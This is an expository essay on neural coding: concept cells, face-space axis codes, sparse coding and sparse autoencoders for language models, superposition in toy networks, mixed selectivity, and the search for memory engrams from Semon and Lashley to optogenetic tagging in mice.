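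In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded far more neurons, 3,109 in 16 patients, and found more effects of context. Each trial began with a question such as "Bigger?" or "Last seen in real life?". The patient then saw two pictures in turn and chose the one that fitted the question better. The firing of 597 neurons depended on which picture was on the screen. This number doesn't show how common such cells are, because the researchers had chosen pictures that triggered responses. The firing of 200 neurons while a picture was on the screen depended on the question. One of them fired more after "Older?", whatever the picture showed.

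Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question, such as a train after the question "Brighter image?", but chance would have produced only about three. Of the 597 picture neurons, 524 showed no general effect of the question. Bausch and colleagues conclude that the brain mostly uses separate cells for content and context, and combines the two by having both kinds of cell fire together.

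That leaves 73 picture neurons, or 12%, whose firing did depend on the question, compared with one of the 33 story neurons. These results are closer than they look, because if 12% of all such cells were sensitive to context, a random sample of 33 would contain one or none about 8% of the time. The two experiments also used different kinds of context. The question determined what patients had to do with the picture, whereas the story only presented the person alongside other facts.

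Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, take the opposite view, that a neuron can stand for a whole remembered event. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that research reporting such neurons compared learning and recall in only one trial per event. The participants may also have thought of the same person or thing both times. To rule that out, an experiment needs two memories that share a person, as in the stories about Jackie Chan. The objection is good, but given the 50 combination neurons, it would be too strong to say that human neurons never respond to an item only in a particular context.

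### Faces that look alike

Another challenge concerns what the cells respond to in a picture. Researchers can place each picture in the activation space of an artificial neural network, where similar pictures lie close together. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* contrasts neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, whose firing rises steadily as a face moves along an axis of such a space, with neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, which respond to faces within a particular region of it. In line with this, *Task Modulation of Single-Neuron Activity in the Human Amygdala and Hippocampus* reports that 6.2% of neurons there met the criterion for following an axis in one version of the test, close to the roughly 5% expected by chance.

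Researchers call cells with such regions "feature neurons". *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* extends the idea from faces to objects, using recordings from 15 patients who looked at 500 photographs from 50 categories.

A feature neuron can easily look like a concept cell. A network trained on faces puts pictures of the same person close together in its later layers. A neuron whose region covered Aniston's pictures would respond to seven different photographs of her and to almost nobody else. It would pass the ROC test, but it might also respond to a stranger who looked like her.

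Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the researchers in the main experiment on faces showed each picture only once and counted anything more than two standard deviations above the resting level as a response. Random variation alone would exceed that threshold about once in 44 times if the noise were normally distributed. They also object that the regions had convoluted shapes, with weak responses inside them and strong ones outside, and that the cells responded after about 438 milliseconds, which is late for visual perception.

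The odd shapes are a more serious problem than the low threshold. Random false alarms from a low threshold would be scattered over the whole space, so they can't easily explain why responses cluster, unless the researchers drew the regions flexibly enough to fit noise. The late timing is weak evidence because we can't infer what makes a cell fire from when it fires. The units in the 2005 study also began responding only after about 300 milliseconds.

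The better arguments that these cells encode concepts come from responses that visual appearance can't explain. In the experiments that Arruda and Quian Quiroga review, a neuron that responded to one picture but not another began to respond to both after the patient learned to associate them. The pictures hadn't changed, so a fixed region of visual space can't account for the new response. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also describe a cell that responded to the inside and outside of an aeroplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!*.

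Concept cells can also be tested during recall, when nothing is on the screen. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) had patients learn a story made up of pictures and then name its contents in order. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their preferred picture appeared as feedback. These cells had responded to their pictures and names before the patients learned the story, so the task hadn't created their preferences. The cells became active again during sleep, though not in the order of the story.

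However, many of the neurons in the same experiment could still be feature neurons. Of 1,415 units, 314 responded to exactly one picture, but only 86 of those also responded to its written name. The other 228 may include cells tuned to how things look. Some may instead respond too weakly to words, since names and pictures also produced different responses in the 2020 experiment.

Many individual cases fit both accounts. Roy cites a neuron that fired for pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. The two women had acted together in *The Color Purple*, so the cell may reflect an association. But the response to Goldberg could equally have come from something their photographs had in common. Only the response to Winfrey's name rules out a purely visual explanation for the cell as a whole.

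### Words as vectors

Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded from 287 neurons in 13 people who listened to sentences while awake during brain surgery. They represented each word's meaning with a word embedding, a vector of 300 numbers that a computer program learns from the contexts in which the word occurs. The vector for "clouds" is close to the one for "rain" and far from the one for "dad". Language models also turn words into broadly similar vectors. The researchers grouped the vectors into nine categories, including food, animals, actions and names, and checked whether each neuron's firing distinguished one category from the rest.

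They found 48 such neurons. Most of those they examined in detail responded selectively to only one category, but far less exclusively than the Aniston unit. On a scale from 0 (equal responses to all nine categories) to 1 (responses to only one), the neurons averaged about 0.3. A program could use their combined activity to pick the right category for a new word about 31% of the time, against 11% by chance. With vectors from a different embedding model, its accuracy was 25%.

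Selectivity also depended on context. When patients heard the same words in a random order, average selectivity in one group of neurons fell from 0.34 to 0.19. The embeddings in this experiment can't capture that effect, since they give "rose" the same vector whether it is a flower or the past tense of "rise". The neurons followed the embedding's categories to some extent, but this doesn't show that they store anything like its 300 numbers.

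Concept cells that ignore context, such as one for Jackie Chan, and word-meaning cells that depend on it, such as one for food, can both exist. Jamali and colleagues recorded the word-meaning cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, not in the hippocampus. They also tested everyday words, whose meaning often depends on the sentence, while the story experiments used familiar people and places, which remain the same in any story.

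### Facts, stimuli or definitions?

Much of the disagreement about concept cells comes from researchers' choices of stimuli, which are reasonable but make some explanations easier to find than others. Researchers who show many pictures of a few celebrities tend to find cells that follow identity, because they vary identity. Those who show 500 photographs of everyday objects, none personally important to the patient, are much more likely to find responses that follow visual similarity and unlikely to find ones that follow personal associations.

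Definitions account for another part. In 2005, a unit counted as invariant if it responded mainly, but not necessarily only, to one person or thing. Niediek and colleagues require a concept cell to respond to exactly one of the pictures shown and also to its written name, and they excluded 25 units that responded to more than one picture. Some cells that meet the first definition respond to two people, which the second definition rules out. Arruda and Quian Quiroga still call a cell that responds to both Aniston and Kudrow a concept cell, and they treat its second response as evidence of how memory links people. Someone could cite the second definition to argue that concept cells are grandmother cells, but the cells' selectivity would follow from the definition and wouldn't be a discovery about the brain.

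One disagreement is factual, and an experiment could settle much of it. After finding a cell that responds to an actress, researchers could show the patient strangers who look like her, co-stars who don't, and all of their names, including hers, enough times to measure weak responses. A feature neuron should respond to the look-alikes but not to the names. A concept cell should respond to the actress's name and perhaps to some of the co-stars, but not to the strangers unless the patient mistakes one for her.

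## Distributed codes, mixed selectivity and superposition

A cell that responds to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow can't by itself show which of them is present. Distinguishing them takes other cells, and how those cells do it depends on the code. Three terms for codes are easiest to define using a table with a row for each item, such as a face or a word, a column for each unit, and a mark wherever an item activates a unit.

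In a local code, each unit responds to only one item, so activity in a single unit is enough to identify the item. Several units may respond to the same item. In a distributed code, each item activates many units and each unit helps code many items, so only the pattern across units identifies the item. In a sparse code, each item activates only a small fraction of the units.

"Sparse" describes what fraction of units is active for each item, while "local" and "distributed" describe whether items share units. Suppose each item activates ten of 1,000 units, or 1%. If the groups of ten never overlap, the code is local and can represent at most 100 items. If they can overlap, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups. A code that used 100,000 of these would be distributed, with each unit active for 1,000 items on average, but just as sparse as the local one. A local code also needn't be sparse.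 If four units each stand for one compass direction, a quarter of them are active at any time.

Waydo and colleagues estimated that neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to about 0.5% of stimuli. This shows that the code there is sparse, but not whether it is local.

### Face cells and their axes

The inferior temporal cortex of macaques contains face patches, small regions with many face-selective cells. In the patch called AM, researchers had found cells that responded to only a few individuals, whichever way the head was turned, and had suggested that these cells represented particular people. Chang and Tsao (2017) tested this idea against the alternative that no cell represents a particular person in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*.

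Chang and Tsao marked 58 points on each of 200 photographs of faces to record the outline and the position of the features. The positions of these points describe the face's shape. A computer then warped every photograph until its points matched the average positions, and they called the remaining differences between the photographs "appearance". They summarised shape with the 25 dimensions along which it varied most, and did the same for appearance. Each face thus became a list of 50 numbers, or a point in a 50-dimensional "face space" with the average face at the centre.

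Two monkeys saw 2,000 artificial faces drawn at random from this space, each for 150 milliseconds and three to five times in all. Chang and Tsao recorded from 205 cells, 99 in AM and 106 in two patches at an earlier stage. They calculated each cell's spike-triggered average, the method that recovers a simple cell's filter, but with faces in place of patterns of light. This gave each cell an axis through face space. The further a face lay along the axis, the more the cell fired, with no peak in between. In the notation of *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, a later study of the same code,

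r = c·f + c₀

where r is the cell's response, f the list of numbers for the face, c the cell's axis and c₀ a constant.

A toy example with two cells shows how such a code identifies a face. Each face has a shape value s and an appearance value a, both 0 for the average face. One cell fires at 20 + 10s spikes per second and the other at 20 + 6s + 8a. If the rates are 30 and 34, the first gives s = 1, and the second then gives a = 1. The first cell alone can't identify the face, because it fires at 30 for every face with s = 1, whatever its appearance.

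Chang and Tsao solved the same problem with 205 cells, describing each face with 50 numbers. They fitted the equations to the responses to 1,999 faces, used them to estimate the 50 numbers for the remaining face, and repeated this for every face. When they compared an estimate with 40 faces from the set, the closest match was correct about 75% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. They recorded the cells at different times and pooled the results, so this shows how much information the cells carry but doesn't show that the brain reads it out this way.

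Decoding alone couldn't rule out cells that each stand for one person, since a population of such cells would also carry information about faces. Better evidence comes from changing faces only in directions perpendicular to a cell's axis. A cell that stood for one person should respond less as a face moved away from that person's in any direction, while a cell that only measured position along an axis should not respond differently to perpendicular changes. Chang and Tsao calculated some cells' axes during the recording and showed the monkey faces made to test each cell. Responses changed steeply along the axis and hardly at all across it, even between faces that looked very different. In 32 cells, the axis model also explained 57% of the variation in responses to new faces, against 42% for a model based on distance from one face. Noise in the responses limited any model to about 71%.

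Some AM cells still responded to very few faces. To measure this, Chang and Tsao used

sparseness = (mean of R)² / (mean of R²)

where R is the cell's response to each face. For a cell that responds equally to k of N faces and not at all to the rest, this works out at k/N, so a low value means a selective cell. The selective cells turned out to have axes too. They began to fire only when a face lay far along the axis, which few faces did, and some of the faces that excited them had no obvious resemblance to each other. An experimenter with a small set of photographs could easily have taken such a cell for a detector of one person.

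Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on the study, objected that others had proposed population coding of faces long before, and that a single neuron for a single face was a straw man. They are right that the idea of population coding was older. But Konorski had seriously proposed cells for faces, and researchers had described some AM cells as coding particular individuals, so the single-neuron hypothesis was worth testing.

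Bowers's objection about familiarity is harder to dismiss. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* acknowledges that researchers had previously examined the axis code only with unfamiliar faces.

The axes also don't show which properties of a face a cell responds to. Most of Chang and Tsao's dimensions change several parts of the face at once. The main shape dimension, for example, alters the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* reports an experiment that swapped the eyes, mouth, head and body between pictures of macaques. Cells in AM and a neighbouring patch responded mainly to single parts, with little selectivity for combinations. The two findings are compatible. A cell driven only by the eyes would still have an axis in any space in which the eyes vary, but that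 axis would look like a mixture of many dimensions.

A cell's axis also changes during its response. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects and tracked each cell's axis over time with a 20-millisecond window. They placed faces and objects in one space, taken from an artificial network trained to classify images. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, a cell's axis for faces matched its axis for objects. This shared axis pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, which is useful for detecting faces. At around 100 milliseconds, the code changed in less than 20 milliseconds. In the middle patch, ML, 62% of cells reversed their tuning along the two main dimensions, and the cells became tuned to finer details that help to tell faces apart. Objects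 caused no such switch. Chang and Tsao had used responses from 50 to 300 milliseconds for their decoding, so their axes average over both stages.

### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

Chang and Tsao chose the dimensions of their face space before they recorded anything. Another approach is to have a computer program find the patterns that make up the data, given only a general assumption about them. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), assumed that any natural image is a sum of a few patterns from a large set. Their program minimised the cost

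E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

Here I is the image, the φᵢ are the patterns, and each coefficient aᵢ is the amount of φᵢ in the image. The first term is the squared error between the image and the weighted sum of the patterns, added up over all pixels. The second term penalizes spreading activity over many coefficients. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty, and σ is a scaling constant.

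Olshausen and Field tried three versions of S, with similar results. The simplest is the absolute value, |x|. Suppose σ is 1 and two descriptions of an image are equally accurate, one with a single coefficient of 1 and the other with two coefficients of 0.71. The sum of the squares is the same, but the penalty is 1 for the first description and 1.42 for the second, so the program favours the first.

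For each image, the program kept the patterns fixed and found the coefficients that minimised the cost function. It then adjusted the patterns slightly to lower the function's average value over many images. Olshausen and Field started with 192 random patterns and trained them on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings. After about 400,000 patches, most had become small, oriented strips of light and dark, much like the receptive fields that Hubel and Wiesel had mapped in simple cells. Olshausen and Field also mapped the program's units with spots of light, as a physiologist would, and got similar fields.

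This shows that requiring a code to be accurate and sparse is enough to produce receptive fields like those of simple cells. It doesn't show that the cortex's code meets the same requirements. Olshausen and Field noted that several other learning methods seemed able to produce similar results. Their program also didn't account for complex cells or for selectivity to the direction of movement.

A sparse autoencoder does nearly the same thing with a network's activations in place of pixels. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, took vectors x of 512 or 1,024 activations from two small language models and trained an autoencoder to compute

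c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of the matrix M is a direction in activation space, and together the rows form the "dictionary". The coefficients c state how much of each direction is present, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ |cᵢ|

which is again squared error plus a weighted penalty on the coefficients. Cunningham and colleagues call the underlying task equivalent to the one that Olshausen and Field had worked on.

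| | Sparse coding (1996) | Sparse autoencoder (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Patches of images | Activations of a language model |
| What it learns | Patterns | Directions |
| Penalty | \|x\| or one of two alternatives | \|x\| |
| Coefficients | Positive or negative | Zero or positive |
| How it finds the coefficients | A new search for each image | One fixed calculation |

The dictionary can have more entries than the data have dimensions. Olshausen and Field examined this case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) reported splitting a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 directions.

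The last row of the table is important because a search for each input is slow but can find the best coefficients, while a fixed calculation is fast but may miss them. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that the usual kind of encoder cannot fully recover the true coefficients under conditions where recovery is possible in principle. In simulations for *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the slow method recovered the original coefficients almost perfectly once it had enough measurements, while sparse autoencoders levelled off at scores of 0.2 to 0.5, where 1 is perfect. One comparison in that paper indicated that most of the shortfall came from the dictionaries the autoencoders had learned. A network may therefore contain a feature that a sparse autoencoder fails to find. Reconstructing the activations well doesn't show that the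 autoencoder has learned the right dictionary either, because more than one dictionary might reconstruct them.

### Three features in two dimensions

A dictionary of 4,000 directions makes sense for 512 units only if a network can store more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) investigates how a network could do this through superposition, in which the features' directions overlap slightly. Two units and three features are enough to work through the idea by hand.

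We can draw the two units as the horizontal and vertical axes of a sheet of paper, and features A, B and C as arrows of length 1 from the centre, at 30, 150 and 270 degrees. When several features are present, the network adds their arrows. To read out a feature, we multiply the activity by that feature's arrow, entry by entry, and add up the results. Any two arrows are 120 degrees apart, so when only one feature is present, the readout for each of the other two is −0.5.

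| Features present | Horizontal unit | Vertical unit | Readout of A | Readout of B | Readout of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is present, a threshold at zero removes the negative readouts and leaves the right answer, so two units have stored three features without error. If A and B are present together, each readout is only 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and all the readouts are zero.

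Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. If each of three features is independently present in 5% of inputs, about 5% of the inputs with at least one feature have more than one. If each is present in half of inputs, that share rises to 57%.

The threshold is just as important. Without it, the two readouts of −0.5 would add a squared error of 0.5 whenever a feature appeared alone. Shortening the three arrows would reduce the total error to 0.33 at best. A network that gave A and B a unit each and ignored C would have an error of 1 when C appeared and 0 otherwise, which also averages 0.33 if the features are equally common. Representing the third feature would therefore gain nothing.

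An experimenter who recorded only the vertical unit would find that it responds equally, at 0.5, to A and B. If A were dogs and B were bridges, the unit would look polysemantic. It responds to both only because their arrows have the same height, even though dogs and bridges have nothing in common in this network.

### Toy models and later theory

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer units and then restore it, using

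x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

"Toy Models of Superposition" used synthetic data, so the features were known in advance. Each feature was absent with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. When a network had two units for five features that were nearly always present, it gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. When the features were equally important and each was present only 5% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. Networks without a ReLU never stored more features than they had units.

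To measure how crowded the features were, they defined the share of a dimension that each one gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction with length 1. For the three arrows above, the share is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two-thirds, as expected when three features share two dimensions. In networks with 400 features and 30 units, the shares clustered at values corresponding to regular shapes, such as two-thirds for triangles and two-fifths for pentagons. The average share stayed at one half over a wide range of sparsity, with features arranged in opposite pairs.

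These experiments showed that simple networks can learn superposition without being designed to, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Nobody has a list of a language model's features to check results against.

Theorists have since tried to explain when features should be recoverable. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, combine two sets of results. According to one set, a network trained to classify will, under certain assumptions, represent the underlying variables in its data as sums of directions. As an illustration, they added a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was approximately its activations for a picture of both. The assumptions are demanding, since training must reach the best possible solution and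 the task must depend on all the variables.

The other results come from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements. If k out of n features are present at a time, the number of suitably random measurements needed is about

C × k × ln(n/k)

where C is a constant. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found that a value of about 2 fitted its simulations. With 10,000 features, ten of them present at a time, that comes to about 138 units. A layer can thus hold far more features than it has units and still allow an outsider to recover them, provided that they really are sparse and that their directions are spread out enough.

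The word "superposition" has two meanings. The abstract of the 2025 paper describes it as concepts being "linearly overlaid", following Paul Smolensky's 1990 definition. The abstract of the journal version, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026), instead defines it as linearly representing more concepts than there are neurons, which is what Elhage and colleagues mean. Two features that share two units are in superposition by the first definition if their activity patterns add linearly, but not by the second, because there are no more features than units. A polysemantic unit therefore doesn't show by itself that a network represents more features than it has units.

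### Three causes of mixed tuning

That a unit responds to unrelated things is an observation. Superposition, in the sense of more features than dimensions, is one explanation of it, and there are at least two others. (In recordings from brains, spike sorting can also produce the same appearance by merging two cells.)

A network may have enough dimensions for all its features without aligning each feature with a single unit. If feature A has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and feature B has the direction (0.71, −0.71), the first unit responds equally to both. But the directions are perpendicular, so each feature can be read out exactly even when both are present, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own unit. Neuroscientists would call this linear mixed selectivity. Elhage and colleagues explain that it should be common wherever nothing in a network's design makes individual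 units special, as in the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Rotating all those lists in the same way and undoing the rotation in the next layer would leave the network's behavior unchanged.

Face cells fit this description fairly well. Each cell's axis mixes several of the 50 dimensions, but the 205 recorded cells outnumber the dimensions, and a weighted sum of the cells' responses recovers each dimension.

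A unit has nonlinear mixed selectivity when its response to two things together isn't the sum of its responses to each. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued that this property is important, using recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Many of the neurons were hard to interpret because they responded to mixtures of the objects, their order and the task. The review *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* summarises the main finding, which is that the population's activity has more dimensions when neurons respond to nonlinear mixtures than when they respond to single conditions or to linear mixtures.

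The exclusive-or problem shows why more dimensions are useful. Suppose a monkey must press a lever if exactly one of two lights is on. Let a and b represent the two lights, each equal to 1 when its light is on and 0 when it is off. Suppose also that a later cell can only compare a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold.

| Lights on | Unit 1: a | Unit 2: b | Linear mixture: a + b | Nonlinear mixture: a × b | Press? |
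|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| First only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No |

No weights work with units 1 and 2 alone. Each weight must exceed the threshold for either light alone to trigger a press, and the threshold can't be below zero, or the cell would respond to darkness. The two weights together therefore exceed the threshold too, so the cell also responds when both lights are on. Adding the linear mixture doesn't help, because the later cell could already calculate it from units 1 and 2. With the nonlinear mixture, the cell can calculate a + b − 2ab, which is 0, 1, 1 and 0, the right answer in every row.

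When the population contains only units 1, 2 and their linear mixtures, the four conditions lie in a plane, and a threshold on a weighted sum can make 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no divisions of them. The nonlinear unit lifts one condition out of the plane, so all 16 become possible. Nonlinear mixing thus makes later decisions easier by using three dimensions for two variables. Superposition instead saves space by fitting three features into two dimensions, but this causes errors when features coincide.

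Rigotti and colleagues also reported that the dimensionality fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the monkeys needed the extra dimensions to do the task. It is less certain how common neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas, though more in the prefrontal one. In the human recordings by Bausch and colleagues, only a small minority of cells were selective for particular combinations of picture and question.

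### Telling them apart

Recording from one unit can reveal nonlinear mixing. The experimenter presents A alone, B alone, both and neither, and calculates

interaction = r(both) − r(A) − r(B) + r(neither)

This is zero for a linear mixture and 1 for the unit a × b. The test for linearity isn't conclusive, because a neuron that adds up its inputs can fail it when its firing rate reaches zero and can't fall further. If C would lower the rate of a neuron that is already silent, C will seem to have no effect alone but a strong effect when A is also present.

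No such test on a single unit can distinguish superposition from a rotated basis. The vertical unit in the example with three arrows responds at 0.5 to A, 0.5 to B and 1 to both, and the first unit in the rotated example responds at 0.71, 0.71 and 1.42. Apart from scale, they behave identically. Even recording from every unit won't help if the experimenter varies only A and B, because two dimensions have room for both features. To find evidence of superposition, the experimenter has to vary more features than there are dimensions, in many combinations.

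| | Rotated basis | Superposition | Nonlinear mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the activity | As many as the features | Fewer than the features | More than the variables |
| Weighted sums recover every feature or variable | Exactly | With interference | Exactly, if the population has enough dimensions |
| A weighted sum can solve exclusive-or | No | No | Yes |

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network and present millions of inputs, so they can reliably count the dimensions of its activity. In a brain, they record a tiny sample of neurons under a few dozen conditions. The recorded activity can't have more dimensions than there are neurons or conditions in the experiment, so researchers may underestimate the true number, though noise can make it seem larger.

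The number of features is harder to establish because it depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues chose the features in their toy networks, and the researchers chose the variables in the monkey experiments. If "both lights are on" counts as a feature in its own right, the unit a × b is no longer mixed. It detects one of three features, each with its own unit and dimension. The recordings would be the same under either description, and there is no agreed list of features for a language model that would decide between them.

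## Engrams: the search for the physical trace of a memory

Researchers identify a face cell or a concept cell by what makes it fire. But a memory can last for months without being recalled, so something in the brain must stay changed between learning and recall. Neuroscientists call this lasting change an engram.

The German zoologist Richard Semon coined the word "engram" in 1904. In *The Mneme*, the English translation of his book, Semon (1921) defined an engram as an "enduring though primarily latent modification in the irritable substance produced by a stimulus". "Irritable substance" was his term for any living matter that reacts to stimuli.

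Semon's first example is a trusting young dog that some boys pelt with stones. Before the attack, the dog did not react to a boy bending down. Afterwards, the same sight makes it run away howling, generally for the rest of its life. Between such encounters the dog seems unchanged, so Semon had to infer the engram by comparing its behaviour before and after the attack. A weaker or different stimulus must now bring back a response that only the original one used to cause. He called this reawakening "ecphory" (roughly, retrieval).

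Semon said what an engram does and how to tell that an animal has one, but not what it is made of. Schacter, Eich and Tulving (1978), in *Richard Semon's Theory of Memory*, explain that he thought physiologists knew too little to make speculating about this worthwhile. Some critics took his silence to mean that he believed in a non-physical life force. He replied that he was as able as anyone to draw engrams as tiny particles packed together, but preferred "an honest note of interrogation".

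Semon was sensibly cautious about the physical nature of the engram, but he defined it so broadly that it also covered plants and heredity. He believed that offspring inherit engrams from their parents, and he applied the same laws to memory and to the growth of embryos. Schacter and colleagues consider this a key scientific error. They also found only one experiment that directly tested his ideas about human memory.

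### Lashley's lesions

The American psychologist Karl Lashley made the term "engram" famous. According to *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, he used it to mean the location of a memory trace, so the question became where engrams are.

Lashley trained rats to run mazes of varying difficulty, removed pieces of their cerebral cortex and tested what they remembered. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?* describes one experiment in which he injured between 14 and 50% of the cortex in 19 rats. Thompson recounts in *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)* that the size of the damage mattered a great deal, especially in the harder mazes, but its location made no difference. If a habit were a chain of connections in one spot, destroying that spot should have abolished the habit, and damage elsewhere should have done little. In 1950 Lashley joked that the evidence sometimes made him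 feel "that learning is just not possible".

According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), Lashley concluded that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex. People often misremember his conclusion as "memories are everywhere in the brain".

Even this didn't follow from the maze results. The psychologist Walter Hunter pointed out that a larger lesion also deprives a rat of more of its senses, so the rat may do worse because it has fewer cues to go by. Lashley had a partial answer. *Notes on Lashley's search for the engram*, Mosby's blog summary of the 1950 paper, describes blind animals that learned a maze and could no longer manage it after Lashley removed their visual cortex. Since they were already blind, losing sight can't explain their failure. Still, Thompson and Krupa say in *Localization of Memory Traces* that researchers never really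 resolved the issue for complex mazes.

They add that the hippocampus, which Lashley was not targeting, is important for this kind of memory. The choice of task also mattered. If an experimenter repeatedly sounds a tone just before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink at the tone. Researchers traced this memory to one small region of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, with further storage sites in the cerebellum's cortex. Someone who had studied only blinking might have concluded that engrams have precise locations.

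Lesions can also miss an engram made of particular cells, because a knife cannot pick out cells that are scattered. Suppose a habit depends on 1,000 specific cells spread evenly over the cortex. Removing any fifth of the cortex destroys about 200 of them, so the damage depends on the size of the lesion and not its location, as Lashley found. *Catching the engram* notes that lesions also cut fibres that only pass through an area, and that they are irreversible, which makes it hard to tell whether an animal has lost a memory or the means of retrieving it.

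### How to tag a memory

To pick out scattered cells, experimenters needed to mark them by their earlier activity. Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues, in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT, reported a way to do this in 2012, using *c-fos*, a gene that neurons switch on for a while after strong activity. *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* explains the genetics. The mice carry an extra gene that makes the protein tTA whenever *c-fos* is on. A virus injected into the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, adds the gene for channelrhodopsin, a channel that makes a neuron fire in blue light. Only tTA can switch on this second gene, and the drug doxycycline prevents tTA from doing so.

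The experiment then runs as follows:

1. The mouse eats food containing doxycycline, so no cells are tagged whatever it does.
2. The experimenters withdraw the drug, usually for about a day, then put the mouse in a new box and give it electric shocks to the feet. Active cells make tTA and, through it, the light-sensitive channel.
3. The mouse goes back on the drug, which ends the tagging.
4. The experimenters put the mouse in a different, harmless box and shine blue light into the dentate gyrus through an optical fibre.
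5. They measure how long the mouse freezes, meaning that it stays motionless, as frightened mice do.

In the 2012 experiment, the mice froze more when the light was on. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) reviews this result and the next one. The controls matter as much as the main finding because light in the brain might frighten any mouse.

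| Mice | More freezing under light? | What the group tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged while learning that a box brings shocks | Yes | |
| Tagged in the box but never shocked | No | Whether firing these cells is frightening in itself |
| Shocked, with a fluorescent marker instead of the channel | No | Whether the light or the surgery causes freezing |
| Tagged in a harmless box, then shocked in another box with tagging off | No | Whether any tagged cells will do in a mouse that has learned fear |

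In 2013 Ramirez, Liu and colleagues at the same laboratory made mice fear a place where nothing bad had happened. They tagged the cells that were active while a mouse explored box A. The next day they shocked the mouse in box B while using light to make the tagged cells fire. Back in box A, the mouse froze, though it had never been shocked there. It did not freeze in a third box, so it had not become more fearful everywhere. Mice without the light-sensitive channel did not develop the false memory.

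Tagging cells in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, didn't work. However, *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* (2022) reports that CA1 cells respond better to 4 flashes per second than to the 20 that work in the dentate gyrus. A negative result can therefore occur because the experimenter stimulated the cells at the wrong rate, rather than because the cells have a different function.

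### Memories that survive amnesia

In 2015, Tomás Ryan and colleagues found that a memory can survive in mice with amnesia even when ordinary cues no longer bring it back. Drugs that block protein synthesis cause amnesia if an animal receives them around the time of learning, and many neuroscientists took this to mean that the memory never forms properly. Ryan's team tagged dentate gyrus cells while mice learned to fear a box, then injected either such a drug or saline. The drugged mice later froze much less in the box than the others. But when light activated the tagged cells in a harmless box, both groups froze about equally. The drugged mice still froze little when returned to the original box without light.

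*What is memory?*, a 2016 collection of short essays, explains that learning normally strengthens the synapses of engram cells. Ryan's group also examined the cells and found that the drug had prevented this strengthening, but the tagged cells had kept their preferential connections to tagged cells in the next area. The researchers concluded that the pattern of connections stores a memory and that an animal needs stronger synapses to retrieve it.

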